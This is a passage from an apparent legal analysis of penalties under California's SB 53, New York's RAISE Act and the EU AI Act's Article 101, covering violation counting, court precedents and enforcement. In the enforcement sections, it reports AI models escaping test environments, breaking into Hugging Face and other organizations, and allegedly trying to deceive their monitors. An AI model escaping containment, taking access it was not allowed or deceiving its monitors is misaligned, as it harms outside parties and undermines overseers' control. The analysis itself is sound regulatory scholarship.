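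Bores and Gounardes answered that California's law should be a minimum. Bores said the final RAISE Act proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed, but a first step. Gounardes called the RAISE Act the strongest law in the country. Both were defending the whole agreement, and neither explained in the published remarks why they had accepted penalties a tenth the size of the original ones.

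The California sponsors put more weight on what the state would learn. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency rules produce evidence that can guide later regulation, while nobody knows what harms AI will cause. Wiener told the September hearing that the bill was "very light touch" and would protect innovation, because a serious accident would provoke a harsher response. Some critics of the final text also saw value in a small penalty. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, thought companies would have no reason to comply without a penalty, and that even a low fine sends a message.

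### Penalties that do not depend on harm

SB 53's penalties are smaller than SB 1047's, and the privacy committee called its enforcement "much more lenient." But SB 1047's percentage penalty required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the three enacted laws require neither. Which law is stricter therefore depends on what the developer has done. The table assumes a first violation by a developer large enough that both laws cover it.

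| What happens | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never publishes its safety document, and nobody is hurt | No percentage penalty unless there is an imminent threat | Up to $1 million |
| It skips a safety test it promised to run, and nobody is hurt | No percentage penalty unless there is an imminent threat | Up to $1 million |
| It skips the test, and a death results | Up to 10% of training compute cost | Up to $1 million |
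| It follows its published rules and reports on time, but the model contributes to many deaths | Up to 10% of training compute cost if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the deaths | No penalty |

The New York and Illinois laws give the same results as SB 53 in these cases.

The first two cases are probably more common, and SB 53 lets the attorney general act on them before any harm occurs, without proving that the lapse caused an injury.

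SB 53 sets no penalty for causing a disaster. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is for failing to report one or for breaking one of the act's other rules. A developer that wrote a weak framework, followed it and reported the disaster on time would owe nothing under section 22757.15, however many people died. The San Francisco Public Press therefore misdescribed the law when it calculated that a maximum of $1 million for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life.

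The legislature recognized that disclosure alone would not be enough. It wrote in SB 53's opening findings, as reproduced by AGORA, that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The act does not make a lack of due care a violation, so the state or the victims would have to sue over it under other laws.

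## How violations are counted, and what California has sued for

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cap the penalty for each violation. A developer's maximum total penalty is therefore the cap multiplied by the number of violations, but neither law includes a rule for counting them. Depending on how a court counts, the same conduct could carry a maximum penalty of $1 million or several hundred million dollars.

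California's courts have decided how to count violations for decades under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state sued OpenAI under the UCL in November 2026 over the safety of its model testing.

### Single acts and continuing duties

Some of SB 53's duties can be counted individually, such as the transparency report due with each new model. A developer that skips two of these reports has presumably committed two violations.

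The duties to publish a framework and to follow it are continuous. If a developer publishes no framework for a year, a court could count one violation or one for each day, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $365 million. Similarly, if a company puts the same misleading sentence about its testing in a blog post, a model report and a help page, the act does not say whether that is one false statement or three.

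One lapse can also violate two duties. A large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and give their results, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A developer that skips an assessment promised in its framework has failed to follow that framework, and its transparency report may also be incomplete.

The best argument against counting SB 53 violations by the day comes from California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942 of 2024), which requires large AI companies to help people recognize AI-generated content. That act, in the preceding chapter of the same code, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day of violation separately. The legislature passed SB 53 a year later without such a provision. A court would probably infer that the legislature did not want daily counting, especially since SB 53's cap is 200 times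 as high. The attorney general could reply that the law's silence leaves the choice to the courts, which have sometimes counted by the day without being told to.

### "Subsequent" violations in New York

The RAISE Act has the same gap. It also raises its cap from $1 million to $3 million for a "subsequent" violation without specifying what the violation must be subsequent to.

On the plainest reading, every violation after the first is a subsequent one. An attorney general who proves four violations in one lawsuit could then ask for $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $10 million in all. On a narrower reading, the higher cap applies only once a court has penalized the developer for an earlier violation. All four would then count as first violations, with a maximum of $4 million in total. Courts have often read repeat-offender laws in this narrower way, on the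 theory that the heavier punishment is for people who ignored a warning.

It is also unclear whether the later violation must breach the same duty. A company that files one late incident report in 2027 and publishes an incomplete framework in 2029 has broken the act twice, but not in the same way. Illinois copied New York's two-step caps and will face the same questions.

New York's text gives a clearer hint than California's about whether violations are counted daily. It sets a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements but not for the main violations.

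### How California courts have counted

The UCL allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation and, like SB 53, does not define a violation. Courts decide case by case what counts as one violation, considering the kind of conduct, the number of victims and how often the company repeated it. Three decisions show how much this choice affects the total penalty.

In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer deceived, however many lies that customer heard. Under that rule, five false sentences in one of an AI developer's documents would not be five violations. But SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so counting every reader of the document would be absurd, and a court would need some other unit.

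*People v. Overstock.com* (2017) concerned an online store that had compared its prices with inflated ones. The trial court counted each day as a violation, although the number of people who saw the prices must have been far higher than the number of days. It set penalties of $3,500 a day for the earlier period and $2,000 a day for the later one, and the appeals court upheld the total of about $6.8 million. This is the closest precedent for a defective document that stays on a website.

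*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) produced a much larger sum. The state sued over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, and the trial court found that the company had misled doctors and patients about the mesh's risks. The court counted individual communications, such as brochures and the instructions packed with the devices. It found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, which has the same $2,500 cap and can apply to the same communication. At $1,250 for each of the 275,195 violations, the total was $344 million.

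The appeals court then removed about $42 million for sales conversations and other spoken marketing, because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said in them. That left $302 million, less than half of the $688 million maximum that the trial court could have imposed on its original count of violations.

The case shows that a small cap can produce a large penalty when a company repeats the same deception many thousands of times. Under SB 53, a developer publishes one framework and perhaps a dozen model reports a year, so there are few documents to count, but the cap per violation is 400 times the UCL's. The size of the cap suggests that legislators expected a handful of violations in any one case. A court may not count violations of SB 53 as generously as the *Johnson & Johnson* court counted brochures.

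### The constitutional limit on the total

However a court counts, the total cannot be an excessive fine. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and so does California's own constitution. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a payment is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. The California Supreme Court adopted that test in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), a case about free cigarettes, and listed four considerations:

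- how blameworthy the defendant was
- how the penalty relates to the harm
- what penalties similar laws impose
- whether the defendant can pay

When the appeals court found the penalty against Johnson & Johnson constitutional, it gave heavy weight to the company's ability to pay, given its net worth of about $70 billion. The UCL also directs judges to consider a defendant's assets and net worth when they set a penalty, along with the seriousness, persistence and willfulness of the misconduct, whereas SB 53 mentions only severity.

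A large AI developer's revenue would count against it, because it would make almost any penalty affordable. But if the developer had only left a document incomplete and nobody was hurt, the slight harm would count in its favor. The comparison with similar laws would also help, because $1 million a day looks extreme beside the AI Transparency Act's $5,000 a day or New York's $1,000. The developer could also argue that a law which never defines "violation" gives no fair notice of a penalty in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that had knowingly hidden dangerous test results would have a much weaker case on each point except the comparison with other laws.

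This limit applies to the amount a court imposes. It gives judges a reason to reject a counting method that leads to an enormous total for a minor lapse, but it does not change the cap or settle how to count violations.

### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer leaves a required topic out of its framework for 100 days. During that time it publishes two deficient model reports and corrects one after 60 days and the other after 30. It also posts the same false statement about its safety testing on three pages of its website. The table gives the maximum penalty under four ways of counting, assuming that both laws are in force and that the developer has no earlier violations.

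| How the court counts | Violations | SB 53 | RAISE Act, if "subsequent" means after an earlier penalty | RAISE Act, if it means later in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is one course of conduct | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| One for each document and one for the statement | 4 | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| The same, but one for each page with the statement | 6 | $6 million | $6 million | $16 million |
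| One for each day a document is deficient, and one for each page | 193 | $193 million | $193 million | $577 million |

The range therefore runs from $1 million to $193 million in California, and from $1 million to $577 million in New York. The second row seems the most likely, because the developer did four distinct things and neither law has a provision counting each day as a separate violation. The drafters could easily have added one. The first row would fit if all four failures came from a single decision, such as leaving out one kind of risk everywhere and then claiming to have covered it.

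The false statement is the least certain of the four violations. The law firm ZwillGen notes that only materially false or misleading statements break the rule. The good-faith exception might also apply. Without this violation, the California figure in the second row falls to $3 million.

A court could impose less than the $4 million maximum. If a judge set the penalty at $200,000 for the framework omission, $50,000 for each deficient report and $500,000 for the false statement, the developer would pay $800,000, a fifth of the maximum. These figures are illustrative, since no published decision shows how a judge would measure severity under either law.

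From 2028, California, New York and Illinois could all sue over these failures. If they did, and each act counted as one violation, the combined maximum penalty would be between $12 million and $24 million, depending on the meaning of "subsequent".

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusations under SB 53 in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nolan (2026) later clarified that the company had called its framework's wording ambiguous and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it.

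A developer that writes its own framework is also the first to interpret it. A court would not have to accept the developer's interpretation, but real ambiguity in the framework would make a violation look less severe.

The second set of allegations is more specific. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each:

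- offensive cyber capability
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It described the newer framework as explaining how its practices meet particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

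On the reported facts, the Midas Project has the stronger argument. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it published, and testing a model under a different document does not obviously satisfy that. OpenAI's work under the older framework should still make any violation less severe, because testing models under the wrong framework is less serious than not testing them. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which would give it a better defense to the charge of ignoring its framework, though not necessarily to a charge that its transparency reports were incomplete.

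The maximum penalty in this case also depends on how the court counts violations. It could treat OpenAI's failure to use the tiers as one continuing practice, with a maximum of $1 million, or it could count the three releases, for $3 million, or the twelve missing tiers, for $12 million. The Midas Project appears to count by release, which is probably the most natural unit because OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model.

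The Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty, and outsiders can see only some of the information the law requires from developers. Developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the state confidentially, according to the website of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that the office will publish its first report on such incidents in 2027. A watchdog can notice a missing section in a public document, but it has no direct way to find out that a company failed to report an incident.

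### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

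The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. It counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer even without injury. The attorney general later alleged that OpenAI's models had tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, so a court might disagree with Snow's statement, which is one agency's reading of the law and does not bind a judge.

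It also concerns only the duty to report. A developer can break SB 53 before or during an incident it doesn't have to report, for example by ignoring a security measure in its framework or by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Each of these violations would carry its own penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would have made little difference if its definition of an incident follows California's, because the deadline applies only to events the law covers. Senator Wiener thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

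In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the bill, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Adding safeguards to the act would increase a developer's exposure to penalties even if the cap stayed the same, because the developer would have more duties it could violate. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters (2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

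### The attorney general's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said his office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

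The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading customers and the public about both. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

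OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking civil penalties and an injunction that would change how OpenAI develops and tests models. Boone reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from practices he considers risky (disgorgement). Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes the money as damages, but the complaint's title specifies civil penalties.

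Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to order the removal of conditions that endanger or interfere with a whole community. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court narrowed but largely upheld an order that three companies pay into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. The companies later settled for $305 million. It is unclear how a court would apply that remedy to AI testing, although it could presumably order stronger containment and outside monitoring.

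The UCL penalty depends almost entirely on how many violations a court counts. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a fifth of the cap for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer who received misleading assurances about safety, the maximum would be $1 million for 400 customers and $300 million for 120,000. The allegations of deception may therefore lead to far larger penalties than the allegations of unsafe testing.

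#### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53's penalty clause, which suggests that the state is not asking for that penalty.

California could still use SB 53 in the case, because the UCL prohibits "unlawful" business practices and a plaintiff can prove one by showing that the company broke another law. The complaint's opening allegations include that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. Both resemble violations of SB 53. If the state used SB 53 only in this way, the UCL would cap the penalty at $2,500 per violation.

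Bonta may have passed over SB 53 because its penalty is too small, but other explanations fit at least as well. The state's complaint centers on safety testing, which SB 53 does not require. SB 53's penalty clause also doesn't provide for injunctions or disgorgement, so even a cap of $100 million would not have given Bonta the changes he wants. To prove a framework violation, the state would need details of OpenAI's internal testing, which it says the company has withheld. Finally, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, while the older laws were not written for AI and are probably harder for the federal government to challenge on that ground.

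The suit shows that a developer may have to pay California more than SB 53's cap after a safety failure. The $1 million cap is the maximum for breaking one transparency rule once, so judging whether it is enough also means considering the UCL and nuisance law, which the state can use against other misconduct. How much those laws add is uncertain until a court decides whether they cover the testing of AI models and, if so, how to count violations.

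Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter of 22 November, the most recent public development in the case, and said OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a ruling in the case or of any penalty collected under SB 53.

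## EU fines for providers of general-purpose AI models

The European Commission is looking into the Hugging Face incident over which California sued OpenAI. If it finds that OpenAI breached the AI Act, it can fine the company under Article 101. This article applies to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market. The Act covers providers wherever they have their headquarters, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the text with recent amendments marked. It therefore covers a Californian developer with European customers.

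### What a provider can be fined for

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignores a request for documents or information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- fails to take a measure the Commission has requested
- refuses to give the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate

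The rules in the first item require every provider to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

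The other three grounds protect the investigation. A company that gives a misleading answer can be fined even if its model complies with every rule. The cap is 3%, the same as for a dangerous model. Article 99 of the Act, which covers other kinds of violation, sets a lower cap for misleading the authorities, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

### Where the two limits meet

As a formula, with turnover taken from the preceding financial year, the cap in Article 101 is:

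maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with turnover of up to €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03) and 3% of turnover for providers above that threshold.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
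| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

Because of the fixed amount, the cap is highest relative to sales for the smallest providers. Article 99 gives small companies the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up with €50 million in sales would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate. By contrast, under the American state laws, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue can't owe the main penalty.

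Article 101 also leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking". In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has read that term as covering the whole corporate group when fines are calculated. Article 101 refers only to the provider's own turnover, so a subsidiary that develops models for a larger parent could argue that the parent's turnover doesn't count. The Commission would probably reply that EU law normally treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one business, and that otherwise a company could reduce its fine by moving its models into a subsidiary. SB 53 avoids this dispute because its revenue test expressly includes affiliates.

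Unlike the American laws, Article 101 doesn't set its cap "per violation". The Commission must consider duration among other factors, so a breach that lasts a year justifies a larger fine than one that lasts a week, but the extra days do not multiply the cap. The article does not specify whether two unrelated breaches could each lead to a fine of 3%.

### Why 7% is usually the wrong figure

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring or manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. News reports and company briefings often give this figure as the Act's maximum fine, but the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is lower. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million rather than €700 million.

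An AI developer can still face the higher fine if it also provides an AI system, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and a company that develops both must follow both sets. From 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices include AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer whose own chatbot broke that ban could be fined up to 7% for what the chatbot did, rather than for how the company documented or tested the underlying model.

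### When the duties and the fines began

Under Article 113, parts of the Act took effect on different dates. The chapters on general-purpose models and penalties applied from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for providers of these models. Article 101 and the Commission's powers to investigate providers applied from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. In the year between, providers had duties but could not be fined for breaching them. Shortly before the change, Soares (2026) wrote in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission would "only now" be able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines.

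Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the AI Act. Full enforcement for those models begins on that date, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change any of this. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, does not amend Article 101 or Articles 88 to 94, which contain the Commission's powers over model providers. The package did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which may explain why some people believe that the EU delayed the whole Act.

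Articles 75a to 75d of the amended Act give the Commission's AI Office new powers to supervise AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions. The Office can fine the developer under Article 99 and charge periodic penalties for each day it fails to cooperate or comply with a decision. The amended text limits these powers to AI systems, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial summary, describes them as powers over providers of general-purpose models.

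The daily penalties could matter to a developer that sells its own chatbot. According to the summary, the maximum is 5% of average daily turnover, although the amendment's wording is less clear. At that rate, the penalties would reach 3% of a company's annual turnover after 219 days of refusing to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its list of factors but does not authorize them or set a rate, so a refusal to give access to a model appears to carry only the ordinary fine.

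### From a first question to a fine

The procedure for a fine comes partly from the Act and partly from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A case that goes all the way would usually pass through six steps:

1. The AI Office raises its concerns with the provider informally.
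2. It requests documents or information by a deadline.
3. If the answers don't settle the matter, it evaluates the model or appoints independent experts to do so.
4. The Commission opens formal proceedings.
5. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.
6. It closes the case or adopts a decision imposing a fine, which the provider can challenge before the Court of Justice.

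According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards informal dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. It can use these powers before the Commission opens proceedings, so a request for information does not mean that a fine will follow.

The Commission's power to evaluate models goes well beyond anything in the American state laws. It can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also tell the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses risks a fine for the refusal alone. Before then, access depended on the provider's goodwill. When the EU was pressing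 Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once the new powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

A provider can submit up to 50 pages of argument in its defense, plus evidence. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, under a duty of confidentiality. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

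The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. Every investigative step, including a simple request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) appear to extend the same approach to AI systems.

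Going to court carries a risk for the company, because the judges can also raise the fine.

### How the Commission chooses the amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to set a fine that is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The article provides no formula, starting percentage or minimum, so the Commission can choose almost any amount below the cap.

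The Commission must also take account of a provider's commitments. During an investigation, for example, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to fix a problem, and the Commission can make the offer binding and drop the matter. If the provider breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

The second kind is a commitment under a code of practice. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it, although in 2025 Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies.

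Signing the code doesn't rule out a fine, and Article 101 doesn't specify how much weight code commitments deserve or whether they should raise or lower the amount. Presumably a provider that followed the code carefully and still broke a rule would pay less, because it had made a serious attempt to comply. A provider that signed the code and then ignored it would have a weak case for leniency and would find it harder to argue that it didn't know what the law required.

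### Taking a model off the market

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a provider under Article 93 to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach.

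These powers could cost a developer much more than a fine. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and loses all of that EU revenue when it withdraws its models. After 55 days it would have lost 3% of its annual revenue, the same as the maximum fine. Withdrawing one model out of several would cost less, because many customers would switch to another of the company's products.

Recall works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. If a company has published a model's weights, other people may have downloaded copies, which the company cannot retrieve even if ordered to.

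### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

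OpenAI and Anthropic have received closer attention, OpenAI because of the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic because one of its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it considered insufficient, so it sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its panel of independent scientific experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

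In early December, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any formal proceedings or fines under Article 101 by then. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January.

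#### Two obstacles to a fine over the escapes

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

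The Commission has some support for that view, because at least one duty starts before release. Providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But that duty is much narrower than a duty to contain a model safely during tests. The Commission's case would be stronger if a company had used a model already on sale, or had ignored what the escape revealed about such a model.

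The other obstacle is timing, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the break-in even if the company broke a rule. The Commission could instead look for failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI never corrected.

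Neither obstacle would protect a company that misled the Commission in its replies, because the Commission sent its requests after 2 August and a misleading answer doesn't count as research.

### Fines under other EU technology laws

There are no AI Act fines to study, so the best evidence comes from three other EU laws whose caps also depend on turnover. All three caps are higher than the 3% in Article 101. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and transparency on online platforms, allows up to 6%. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers, allows up to 10%, or 20% for repeat offenses.

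The table covers six prominent fines from 2023 to 2025. Each percentage is the fine as a share of the corporate group's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, converted to euros at roughly that year's average exchange rate. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, and X were private companies, so their percentages are based on press reports of their revenue.

| Company, law and date | Fine | Share of turnover | Cap | Share of the cap used |
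|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, GDPR, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 4% | 27% |
| Uber, GDPR, August 2024 | €290 million | 0.8% | 4% | 21% |
| TikTok, GDPR, May 2025 | €530 million | 0.4% | 4% | 9% |
| Apple, DMA, April 2025 | €500 million | 0.14% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Meta, DMA, April 2025 | €200 million | 0.13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| X, DSA, December 2025 | €120 million | about 5% | 6% | about 80% |

The companies contested these fines, so the amounts they finally pay may be lower.

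The DMA has the highest cap of the three laws, but its two fines were the smallest relative to turnover. The Commission fined Apple for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta for making users choose between paying and accepting personalized advertising. Duration partly explains the small fines, since the Commission penalized Meta for only about eight months of conduct, from when the DMA's duties became binding until Meta changed its offer.

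Meta's GDPR fine for sending Europeans' data to the United States shows how much a fine can depend on who decides it. Ireland's data protection regulator had proposed no fine. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, overruled the regulator and told it to start its calculation between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum.

The exception is X, which the Commission fined over misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The Commission said it based the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches and the number of EU users affected. The fine was close to the cap for X but would have been trivial for Apple, whose sales were more than a hundred times X's. A fine based mainly on the seriousness of the conduct takes a larger share of a smaller company's turnover.

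### The likely size of an AI Act fine

Under Article 101, the fine for a provider with sales of €10 billion would be capped at €300 million. If the first fines took the same share of turnover as the five cases other than X, the provider would pay between €13 million and €110 million. If they took the same share of the cap, it would pay between €4 million and €81 million, because the AI Act's cap is lower. Treating the provider like X would bring the fine to about €240 million, but a company with €10 billion in sales has little in common with X except that the Commission regulates both.

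These ranges probably overstate a typical fine, since the table includes some of the largest fines European regulators have imposed and omits cases that ended with a smaller fine or none. The first fines under the AI Act will probably also be lower because the conduct will have lasted only a short time since August 2026, and no court has yet interpreted the rules. Trade politics may also reduce fines. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an antitrust case, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs.

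The facts of a case could outweigh these considerations. If a provider knowingly concealed a dangerous capability, or its model injured people, the Commission would have good reason to set a fine much closer to 3%. Even the bottom of the first range, €13 million, is more than ten times SB 53's cap for one violation.

A fine is unlikely soon. After opening proceedings, the Commission took about 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under the DMA, and two years to fine X. At those rates, proceedings opened in December 2026 or January 2027 would end between early 2028 and early 2029.

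The AI Office's staffing also limits how many cases it can pursue. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Digital Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for the office, but it gave no number and made the promise subject to the EU's normal budget process.

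## The maximum penalties as a share of developers' revenues

Comparing a fixed cap of $1 million with a cap of 3% of turnover requires a figure for the developer's revenue. Each of the fastest-growing AI companies has several such figures, which differ widely.

### What the developers earn

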